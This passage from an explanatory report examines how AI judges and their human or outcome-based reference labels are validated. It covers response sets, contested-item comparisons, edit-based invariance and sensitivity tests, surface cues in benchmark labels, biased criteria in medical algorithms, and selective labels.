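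In population B, θ is 40% "toxic" only, 30% "not toxic" only and 30% both. Suppose five of every 40 people who accept only "toxic" misread the comment and would mark only "not toxic". The shares become 35%, 35% and 30%. If everyone who accepts both answers then picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, the evaluator sees 35% for "toxic", although the true share of people who would accept that answer is 70%. Error accounts for 5 points of the gap and forced choice for the other 30. The evaluator can't recover θ from the 35% alone, because infinitely many combinations of the three terms would produce it.

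The simplest remedy is to give raters a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets for every item. If a project already has a large set of forced choices, it can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use them to estimate F. In their experiments, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F exactly.

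### How much the wrong format can cost

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each way of measuring agreement with humans, they picked the judge that agreed best, then checked how well it did a practical job, either deciding which AI outputs to filter or estimating how common some property was. Judges picked by the usual forced-choice methods performed as much as 31% worse than judges picked using response sets. In an example from Guerdan's documentation for the accompanying software, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under forced choice.

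Judges differed widely in how they handled uncertain items. When a judge said a summary was not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. (The equivalent figure for population B and the answer "toxic" is 30 out of 60, or 0.5.) On the same task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

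The 31% figure is a worst case and depends on simulated raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who passed over a label would have accepted it if allowed to choose more than one. They tried a range of rates based on the AI judges' behaviour. When the assumed rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, evaluators could do nearly as well with forced choices, provided they compared the full distributions of human and AI answers rather than the majority answers. These experiments don't show whether real raters fall above or below that level. Evaluators could find out for a particular task with little effort by asking some raters both to choose a single label and to mark every label they would accept.

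### Comparing judges with people on contested items

To test whether an AI judge is as good as a human rater, developers usually pool several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and measure how closely the judge matches it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this method can make judges look better than people on the items where people disagree most.

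He and colleagues reanalysed three benchmarks from software engineering. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change), and nine students had rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. The researchers grouped the items by how closely the raters agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

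One question was how well a commit message explained the reason for a change. The six raters had an overall alpha of 0.69, but their agreement varied widely between messages. They gave identical scores to 21% of the messages. On half of the messages, their scores spanned at least two points on a five-point scale, and alpha for that half was only 0.40. On those contested messages, GPT-4 agreed with the median rating at 0.63, apparently much better than humans did.

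That comparison favours GPT-4 because it compares the model with a median, which smooths out individual quirks, but compares people with one another. He and colleagues made it fairer by comparing each person with the median of the other five. Human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. But GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 when they compared it with one rater at a time.

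Selecting contested items creates another bias. Suppose two people answer yes or no to many questions, and an evaluator keeps only the questions on which they differ. Their agreement on those questions is 0% by construction. Any third rater, even one who answers at random, must match exactly one of them on each question, so the third rater's agreement with the two averages 50%.

He and colleagues tested for this effect with the code summaries. On the most contested ones, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 at judging whether a summary covered the right content. They then put a person in the model's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The person beat the baseline by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The apparently superhuman result therefore came from how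 the evaluators selected the items.

The comparison over all items avoids this selection problem. The best judge from each original study still fell below the matched human baseline on all nine measures, by between 0.03 and 0.30, although the gap for readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several AI agents each beat the original best judge on at most four of the nine measures. The three models used prompts from the original studies, so better prompts might have helped them.

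Judges also fell well short on items where the raters were unanimous. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the raters was only 0.63 on the content of Java summaries that all three had scored the same. Selecting unanimous items exaggerates the gap between judge and human agreement, because it sets human agreement at 1.00. Still, rating indeterminacy is a poor explanation for disagreement with a unanimous panel, since either the judge is wrong or all the raters made the same mistake.

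For evaluators who need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score on which 0 means no better than random and 1 means as close to individual raters as they are to each other. It gives more weight to items on which people agree, so the contested half of the commit messages receives 17% of the weight. This keeps noisy items from dominating the result, but it also gives the most weight to any item on which the raters all followed the same misleading cue.

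### What still counts as wrong

When an item has several acceptable answers, a judge can hardly fail under a lenient scoring rule. For example, if the rule requires only that the judge's selections include an answer the raters accepted, a judge that selects every option will always pass.

Guerdan and colleagues avoid this by comparing, for each option, the share of human raters who would accept it with the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it. They square the differences and add them up, so 0 is a perfect match. Suppose 2% of raters would accept "toxic" for the comment "See you on Monday", and all of them would accept "not toxic". A judge that always marks both options gets an error of (1 − 0.02)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.96, while one that always marks only "not toxic" gets 0.0004.

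On the contested comment in population B, 70% of people accept "toxic" and 60% accept "not toxic". Marking both gives an error of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, compared with 0.45 for marking only "toxic" and 0.65 for marking only "not toxic". A judge therefore has to recognize which items are open to interpretation. Its error rises if it accepts an answer that almost nobody finds reasonable or rejects one that many people find reasonable.

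The objection is stronger when human raters accept nearly every answer. If 95% of people accept both answers to every question, a judge can score well by always accepting both, without reading the items. Guerdan responds in the documentation that forcing people to choose would only hide their uncertainty. That is correct, but the test would still be nearly useless for comparing judges. Evaluators who use response sets should therefore report how many items rule out at least one answer.

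A response set also records what raters think is reasonable, and they may be wrong. If every physician on a panel had learned the faulty conversion factor for fentanyl patches, they would all accept the understated dose and reject the correct one. Guerdan's documentation reports that even hastily collected response sets rank judges reliably, because rater error affects only the human side of the comparison. This is plausible for careless slips, but less so for a misconception that some judges share with the raters, since those judges would gain an advantage.

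### Who belongs in the reference population

With response sets, an evaluator still has to decide what share of raters must accept an answer before the system acts on it. Guerdan and colleagues make this an explicit threshold. If 70% of raters accept "toxic", a website with a threshold of 50% removes the comment and one with a threshold of 80% keeps it. A site for children might set the threshold at 20%. The ratings cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on whether it is worse to leave up a toxic comment or to remove a harmless one.

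The choice of raters matters just as much. Suppose 70% of one group would accept the label "toxic" for a certain comment, and 20% of another group would. On a panel with 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second, 60% would accept the label. With the proportions reversed, 30% would. If comments are removed when at least 50% of the panel accepts the label, whether this one is removed would depend on the mix of raters, even though no individual's opinion had changed.

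Whoever recruits the raters usually makes this decision, often based on who is available. In the benchmarks that He and colleagues studied, volunteers rated the commit messages and computer science students rated the readability of code. A judge that matches students' ratings may be useful for teaching, but professional programmers may find different code readable.

Chew and colleagues suggest reporting a system's agreement with particular communities of raters when a task has several coherent interpretations. This shows readers whose views the system follows, but not whose views it should follow. For a factual question, an evaluator can prefer people who have been right before. No such record exists for how offensive a joke is, so the developer has to choose a population and defend the choice.

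Expert panels need the same scrutiny. The panel of three that rated AI responses about mental health was divided. Adding two psychiatrists who put safety first would shift the average rating and could change which AI system scored highest, but it would provide no new evidence about which responses help patients.

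## Testing whether an AI judge tracks what it should judge

An evaluator can learn something about an AI judge without knowing the right rating for any answer. The evaluator changes an answer in a known way, shows the judge both versions, and checks whether the verdict changes when it should. People then only have to agree on what the edit did, which is often easier than agreeing on the right rating.

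### Invariance and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out two tests of whether a judge tracks the property it should judge. A valid judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, which leaves that property unchanged, and changes its verdict after a meaningful edit, which alters the property. Invariance (S) is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity (R) is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes.

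Whether an edit should change an AI judge's judgment depends on the property being judged. Making a sentence more formal should not affect a judgment of its accuracy, but it should affect a judgment of its tone. The size of the edit is a poor guide, since replacing "some" with "all" can change a claim's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it.

Neither S nor R is enough on its own. A judge that calls every answer acceptable has an S of 1 and an R of 0, because no edit changes its verdict. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging S and R gives both judges 0.5, although neither judge's verdict depends on what the text means. Chen and colleagues also prove that any combination of S and R is possible, so a judge shown to ignore length and formatting could still miss any number of real changes.

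A judge can also improve one number while worsening the other. If it counts every small change in its score as a new verdict, R rises and S falls. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a numerical grade, applied their own cutoff, and compared judges only at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90.

They write that they found no earlier work measuring sensitivity this way, but Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had already used both kinds of edit. They inserted errors such as wrong dates and faulty calculations into 1,884 answers, made 516 harmless edits for comparison, and had people vet the errors. Five AI judges missed more than half of the errors on average. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. The original answers didn't need to be perfect, because the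 test was only whether the damaged version scored lower.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 11 of 16 records edited to violate the scoring rubric and on 15 of 16 edited to satisfy it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the violations, with 14 correct verdicts, than on the records edited to satisfy the rubric, with 12. These samples are too small to rank the two models, but the results show why a test needs both kinds of edit.

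### Edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues chose a property that small edits can change cleanly: whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, a study might support the claim "The method may improve performance in this basin." A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, as in "The method may improve performance in all basins." A strength edit covers the same cases but states the claim with more certainty, as in "The method improves performance in this basin."

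One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same. The AI judges came from other model families. Three paid annotators compared the two versions of each sentence, without knowing which was the original, and decided which, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers had decided in advance to discard any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. Across all 478 pairs, two annotators agreed 85% of the time on average.

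An earlier version of the procedure let the checking model decide whether an edit had widened a claim, and the model rejected all 12 of the strength edits in question. It noted each change but judged that it didn't matter. With that filter, the judges would have been tested only on edits that a model could already detect, so people had to make this decision instead.

The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change a claim. If the other 42 had stayed in the test, a perfect judge would have had an R of only about 0.85. AI screening can remove some failed edits, but it can also remove successful ones. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which uses edited customer reviews, a pair of AI judges rejected 84% of the edits that people considered failures and half of those that people considered successful.

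### What the judges missed

The seven judges came from seven developers. On average, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones (R = 0.319), even though people could see the changes in meaning. The judges responded to meaning to some extent, since a meaningful edit was almost six times as likely as a harmless one to change the verdict.

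| Edit | Kind | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Drop a condition of the study | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
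| Harmless edits | Neither | 5.5% |

Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a difference of 0.121. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, although one was by only 0.003. Chen and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that deleting a hedge or a condition leaves a fluent sentence with no visible trace of what is missing. The results for individual edits don't fit that explanation well. Dropping a condition was the strength edit that judges detected most often, and adding "substantially", which leaves an obvious trace, was among the hardest to detect. A different grouping of the edits, which the researchers tried afterwards, fits the results slightly better. The evidence for a general shortfall in sensitivity is therefore stronger than the evidence for a difference between scope and strength.

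The judges varied widely. Llama 4 Scout had an R of 0.093, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, so the average is a poor guide to how the strongest current models perform. The paper reports using four domains but doesn't name them or give separate results for each, and its examples are all single scientific sentences.

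R may also understate what a judge detects, because a grade can drop without crossing the cutoff. Noise makes this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, so it needed a strict cutoff to reach an acceptable S. Chen and colleagues predict that having several judges vote would raise S without changing R, but they have not tested this. Their abstract also states that prompting a model for accuracy moves scope and strength in opposite directions, but they did not run that experiment either.

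### Surface cues in public label sets

If judges miss so many changes, ordinary comparisons with human labels should have exposed the problem. Chen and colleagues suspected that the labels were too easy to predict. They trained simple programs on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, without giving them the question or any evidence. They tested the programs on five public label sets that researchers use to check AI judges.

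Four of the sets contain pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Guessing would pick the labeled answer in 50% of pairs. The programs picked it in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are people's votes between chatbot answers. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of individual answers, and the programs did little better than chance on it.

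With labels like these, a poor judge can agree with voters as often as a better one does. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 50 of 100 pairs, and voters choose it in all 50 of those pairs and in 17 of the others. A judge that always picks the longer answer matches 67 votes, although it is right only half the time. A judge that is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the voters' mistakes, also matches about 67.

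The result means that a judge must agree with MT-Bench's votes clearly more than 67% of the time before its agreement is evidence that it responds to more than surface features. It doesn't mean that a third of the votes are wrong, or that voters simply counted words. Length can be a fair clue to quality, because complete answers are often longer, and strings of characters also carry some information about content. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the gap between human agreement with the labels and the best surface-only program's agreement. If people matched the labels 80% of the time, that gap would be 13 points, leaving a judge little room to outperform the program.

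Removing one cue to the label can create another. RewardBench made its preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, to prevent judges from succeeding by favouring long answers. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, which did best, presents each pair in three different styles, so style is a much weaker cue.

Even correct labels can be useless for checking a judge. Chen and colleagues also examined a dataset built by some of the same researchers. Its labels record which response in each pair was generated as the good one. The surface-only programs picked that response 99.6% of the time, so a judge could get nearly every item right without assessing any claims.

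### Ratings of classroom teaching

Without edited pairs, closer analysis of existing ratings can still reveal problems that don't show up in agreement figures. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in about 300 American classrooms. The 63 raters had passed a certification exam and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but two raters' scores correlated at only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on which of 13 qualities they were rating. Agreement was similarly poor in *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025), where experienced observers had an average weighted kappa of 0.33.

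Hardy compared the raters with five small AI models and with ChatGPT. Hardy had trained the small models on the human ratings, using lesson transcripts. ChatGPT had rated four of the qualities in a 2023 study without such training.

By the usual measures, the trained models looked superhuman. Their ratings correlated with those of a randomly chosen human at 0.33 to 0.57, higher than the corresponding human figure on all 13 qualities. ChatGPT's correlations were close to zero.

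The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that learns from dozens of raters can outdo each of them simply by having less individual noise in its ratings. For the quality of teachers' explanations, two human raters correlated at 0.27. If their errors were independent, the average of a very large panel would correlate with any one rater at √0.27, or 0.52. The trained models reached 0.46.

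Hardy then estimated generalizability, which measures how far ratings reflect lasting differences between teachers:

generalizability = variance between teachers / (variance between teachers + variance from lessons, lesson segments and inconsistent rating)

A low value means that a different lesson or rater could easily put the teachers in a different order.

| Quality | Human raters | Trained models | ChatGPT |
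|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Help with students' errors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The human values are very low, partly because the same teacher's lessons differ. For explanations, differences between teachers accounted for only 12% of the variation in human ratings, while differences between lessons by the same teacher accounted for 21% and differences in rater strictness for 22%.

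When rating explanations, the trained models had higher correlations than human raters but a generalizability of zero. Hardy concludes that they had learned speech patterns that accompany high ratings but need not reflect how well the teacher explains things. One likely reason is that their transcripts did not show who was speaking. Changing the speaker from teacher to student while keeping the words the same would not change the models' input or their rating, so their R for that edit would be exactly 0.

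Hardy also used different lessons by the same teacher to correct for noise in the correlations between human and AI ratings. After the correction, the trained models still appeared to track the human ratings on most qualities, while ChatGPT did not. But because the ratings are so unreliable, small changes in the observed correlations greatly change the corrected ones. For help with students' errors, the correction multiplies the observed correlation by almost nine, so 0.05 becomes 0.44 and 0.10 becomes 0.88.

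Another analysis compared how strictly each rater treated Black and White teachers, relative to the score that all the ratings together implied. ChatGPT was harsher on Black teachers. All the trained models were also harsher on them when rating one quality, developing mathematical generalizations. One human rater was much harsher on them for some qualities. This method cannot find a bias that all the raters share, and Hardy warns that a model trained on their ratings would learn it.

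The trained models could still save money. Hardy estimates that, for some qualities, observing two lessons with their help would give ratings as dependable as those of two administrators who each observed five lessons, an 80% saving. Adding ChatGPT's ratings would have made the human ratings less dependable, though newer models might do better. Hardy advises against using any of these models in practice yet. A follow-up, *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025), offers more useful evidence. It reports that custom models' combined scores were in line with how much students learned, which does not depend on raters' opinions.

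### When people can judge an edit

The edit-based tests still rely on human labels, because annotators decide whether each edit changed the property. The tests are an improvement only if people compare two nearly identical versions better than they rate either version alone.

This is plausible when raters differ mainly in how strict they are. A strict rater might give a lesson 1 out of 3 and a lenient one might give it 3, but both would probably agree that it gets worse if the teacher's correct explanation becomes a wrong one. Each rater's strictness affects both versions equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. In Hardy's data, comparing versions would remove the 22% of the variation in ratings of explanations that came from strictness.

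Some comparisons need hardly any judgment because the answer follows from what the words mean. For example, "all" covers more cases than "some". *LexFlip* (2026) tests whether automatic measures detect changes in legal meaning. One of its edits replaces the French *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). The labels come from the definitions of the words instead of from lawyers. This is reasonable for an edit that turns an obligation into a permission, although *LexFlip* acknowledges that a small study with experts would be stronger.

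Annotators disagree about other small edits. Chen and colleagues had planned to include harmless elaborations, such as expanding "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". But in one batch of 46 pairs with added detail, one annotator thought most of the edits changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers dropped these edits, so their values of S and R describe judges only on changes that people find easy to classify. For contested edits, an evaluator could collect response sets instead of forcing annotators to choose one answer.

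People can also agree about an edit and be wrong. Clinicians who believed in the illusory correlation between unusual eyes and suspiciousness would agree that enlarging the eyes in a drawing should raise the rating. A judge that had learned the same rule would receive a high R, while one that correctly ignored the eyes would look insensitive. The edit is small and easy to see, but finding out whether it relates to the patient's character requires evidence from outside the drawing.

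Small comparisons are therefore most trustworthy when the property being judged is in the text itself, such as how many cases a claim covers or whether a calculation is correct. They are much less trustworthy when the text is only evidence of something else, such as a patient's state of mind or how much a class will learn. They also do little to settle disagreements about values. If an edit added a crisis hotline to a reply about self-harm, a psychiatrist who prioritized safety might call it an improvement, while one who wanted to keep the person talking might not.

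A judge that handles every edit correctly may still fail at its actual task. It could learn to look for the word "all" and missing hedges, and *LexFlip* warns that developers could tune a system to such edits without improving its general understanding. A judge may also miss a change in a long document that it would detect in a single sentence. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) examines this by varying the position of a change and the text around it.

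Judges also must compare answers that differ in several ways at once. One answer might overstate a finding while another omits an important side effect. Tests that change one thing at a time can show that a judge responds to both faults, but not whether it weighs them correctly. Safety benchmarks that score whole conversations or long tasks depend heavily on that weighting.

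## Replacing expert opinion with a better criterion

Evaluators who doubt a set of expert labels can choose a different reference instead of trying to correct them. They might compare an AI system's judgments with biopsy results, patients' own reports of pain, or records of whether defendants turned up in court. These are outcome labels, which record what happened instead of what an expert thought. They can reveal that a whole profession is wrong, which a larger panel from the same profession cannot do. But outcomes can also be misleading, and in many cases nobody observes them.

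### Deficient and contaminated criteria

A criterion is deficient if it omits part of the construct. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, give the example of hiring tools, whose developers commonly label a candidate as successful for passing every interview. Employers want someone who will do the job well for years, but the label doesn't measure job performance. A tool could therefore match the labels closely by picking people who talk well in interviews, even if they later do the job badly.

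A criterion is contaminated if the test result influences it. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) describes teachers who rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' scores on an intelligence test. The scores will then seem more predictive than they are. The same happens if a clinician reads a patient's Rorschach report before making the diagnosis that researchers later use to validate the Rorschach.

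A worthless test can look useful if clinicians defer to it even occasionally. Suppose a test flags half of all patients at random, and a clinician would diagnose half of them with depression on other evidence. If the clinician ignores the test, it matches the diagnosis for 50% of patients. If the clinician defers to the test in 30% of cases, the two agree on all of those and half of the rest, or 65% of patients. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, slightly above the Rorschach's average of 0.27 with external criteria. Such contamination may not explain the Rorschach figure, but a validity study should rule it out.

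AI evaluations run the same risk when a physician writes the reference answer after reading the AI system's answer. The physician may adopt the system's diagnosis or overlook whatever it omitted. Evaluators can prevent this by collecting the reference answer before the physician sees the system's answer.

Hunsley and Meyer describe a related problem, source overlap, in which the test and the criterion draw on the same informant. If a parent fills in a questionnaire about a teenager and also answers the interview questions that determine the diagnosis, the questionnaire and the diagnosis will agree partly because the same person supplied the information for both. Lin's comparison of AI ratings with depression questionnaires has some of this overlap, because both depend on what the patient chose to disclose. Researchers cannot detect either problem from reliability figures.

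### What a hospital found behind its AI tools

Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months observing a leading health care organization while its managers tried out five AI tools. Developers had promised impressive performance from all five. Developers typically report performance as an AUC (the chance that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one), the measure Lin used for depression ratings. Several of the tools did extremely poorly in the organization's own trials.

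When the managers looked into a tool for diagnosing breast cancer, they learned that its developers had tested it against radiologists' judgments instead of biopsies or patients' later health. A panel of radiologists had looked at a single mammogram from each patient and judged whether cancer was likely. Measured against those judgments, the tool outperformed every expert in the study, and the result made headlines.

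As the developers said, the comparison was fair to the experts and the tool because both saw the same image, but one image was too little evidence for valid labels. In practice, radiologists compare images from several visits, order ultrasounds, examine the patient and consider family history, and a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. A tool that detected a tumour too faint for the panel to see on one mammogram would have been marked wrong. The managers decided to work with the hospital's data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

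This is a close study of one organization, and the article gives no accuracy figures from the trials. Some of the tools may have failed for other reasons, such as differences between the hospital's patients and those in the developers' data.

Lebovitz and colleagues advise managers to ask how a profession checks its own judgments, and to prefer tools whose labels come close to that standard. This works well for breast cancer, where the standard includes pathology results, but less well for marking the boundaries of brain tumours, for which experts have no agreed standard. It could also fail where a profession's standard is wrong. For example, psychologists who used the Rorschach could have pointed to Exner's manual as their standard, and it included the Depression Index.

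### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Research on knee osteoarthritis shows what a new criterion can add. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't capture. Doctors developed the standard grading system decades ago in white British populations.

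In 2021, American researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays, without using the radiologists' grades. They developed it with data from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

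Reported pain is a usable criterion here even though it also depends on mood and circumstances. The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could predict pain only from something visible there. An X-ray might also reveal a patient's weight or race, so the researchers checked whether this explained the results. The predictions still tracked pain within racial and income groups, and they did not seem to work by estimating body mass.

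If the researchers had used the radiologists' grades as reference labels, they would have counted the network as wrong whenever it detected something the grades missed. The grades and other standard measurements explained only 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest was presumably noise, but some helped to predict pain.

The new measure is still crude. It explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used. They estimated that using it to select candidates for knee surgery would raise the share of Black patients' knees that are eligible from 11% to 22%. They did not test whether surgery would help those patients, which would require a different outcome label.

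### Medical costs instead of medical need

An objective criterion can also do harm. American health systems use software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital. The program was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. That seemed reasonable, because sick people usually cost more to treat and insurers already record the figures.

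The program looked fair when judged by costs. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system reduced the care Black patients received. Costs did not reflect untreated illness, which was more common among Black patients. Testing the program on more patients would not have exposed this problem as long as the label was cost.

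The researchers then trained their own versions on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The paper's abstract reports that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate is from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those near the cutoff were equally ill. A developer who only changed the label should expect a smaller effect.

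The manufacturer later confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. The new label may still have a milder form of the same flaw, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it. People who rarely see a doctor can therefore still look healthier than they are.

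### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Evaluators face selective labels when past decisions determined whose outcomes anyone could observe. Medical researchers call a version of this verification bias. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who seem ill, the results are a poor guide to other patients.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions to illustrate the problem. Only released defendants can miss a court date, so the records do not show what the detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those miss court. If the judges had released everyone, the number who missed court could have been anywhere from 140 to 440, depending on how many of the other 300 appeared.

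An evaluator can narrow this range by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under this assumption, provided that every type of case had some chance of either decision. But the assumption can fail, because a judge may have detained someone based on information missing from the record, such as a threat made in court. Without the assumption, the paper obtains only ranges, and only for certain measures of error.

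After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient whom they do not expect to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) notes that medical researchers usually assume the doctors were right and label the patient as someone who would not have recovered. A model trained on such labels can learn the doctors' mistakes. If other doctors then withdraw life support because of the model's predictions, more patients die and their records seem to confirm those predictions.

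*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose outcome is not. It tests models against known outcomes for the first group and experts' guesses for the second. Evaluators therefore still rely on expert opinion for the patients about whom the model's advice matters most.

Selection can even reverse what a model learns. Suppose doctors can confirm a heart condition only with an invasive test, and only some cases show up on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

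| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with the condition | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Tested patients with the condition | 80 of 125 (64%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Untested patients with the condition | 20 of 875 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The doctors test most people who have an abnormal ECG. They test people with a normal ECG mainly when symptoms or blood results are worrying, so most of the people with a normal ECG who are tested turn out to be ill. A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG means higher risk and would rank the untested patients in the wrong order.

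Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found evidence of this reversal in emergency patients. They trained three models on patients who had undergone catheterization, an invasive heart test, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterized patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Untested patients had no catheterization results, so Schubert and colleagues checked whether the models predicted major cardiac events within 30 days. For these patients, the AUC was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

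The change of outcome could explain part of that drop, but a second experiment suggests it probably doesn't explain all of it. Using data from another hospital, Schubert and colleagues trained models on different types of heart disease and tested them on the same untested patients. Models trained on types that show clearly on an ECG reached 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, reached only 0.31.

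A developer who evaluated the first three models only on catheterized patients would have had no warning. Catheterizing a random sample of the other patients would give better evidence, but few doctors would do that to people who seem well. Thirty-day cardiac events are a practical substitute, although they miss patients who have the disease but stay well for a month.

### Reference answers that can be revised

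When no outcome is available, evaluators can still let someone challenge the reference answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DeepFact* with claims from long AI-written research reports. They asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in reports on the specialists' own research questions, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Working without AI help, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims.

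The researchers had made 120 of the 143 claims false by inserting errors, so a specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims. They may have done better on ordinary claims, since only 27% of the claims without inserted errors were unsupported.

Huang and colleagues then revised the labels by a procedure they call audit-then-score:

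1. Specialists label the claims.
2. An AI system, the challenger, checks the same claims. When it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor compares the two cases and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger. In the main experiment, the specialists audited their own labels.
4. The evaluator scores the challenger against the revised labels.

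The researchers ran three audits, with a stronger challenger each time. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the auditors' easier task of comparing two arguments instead of finding all the evidence themselves. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, which the researchers can't rule out because no group of specialists rechecked their labels without AI help.

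Huang and colleagues also report how specialists' answers changed. The totals match the first audit.

| Specialist's first answer | Challenger's answer | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

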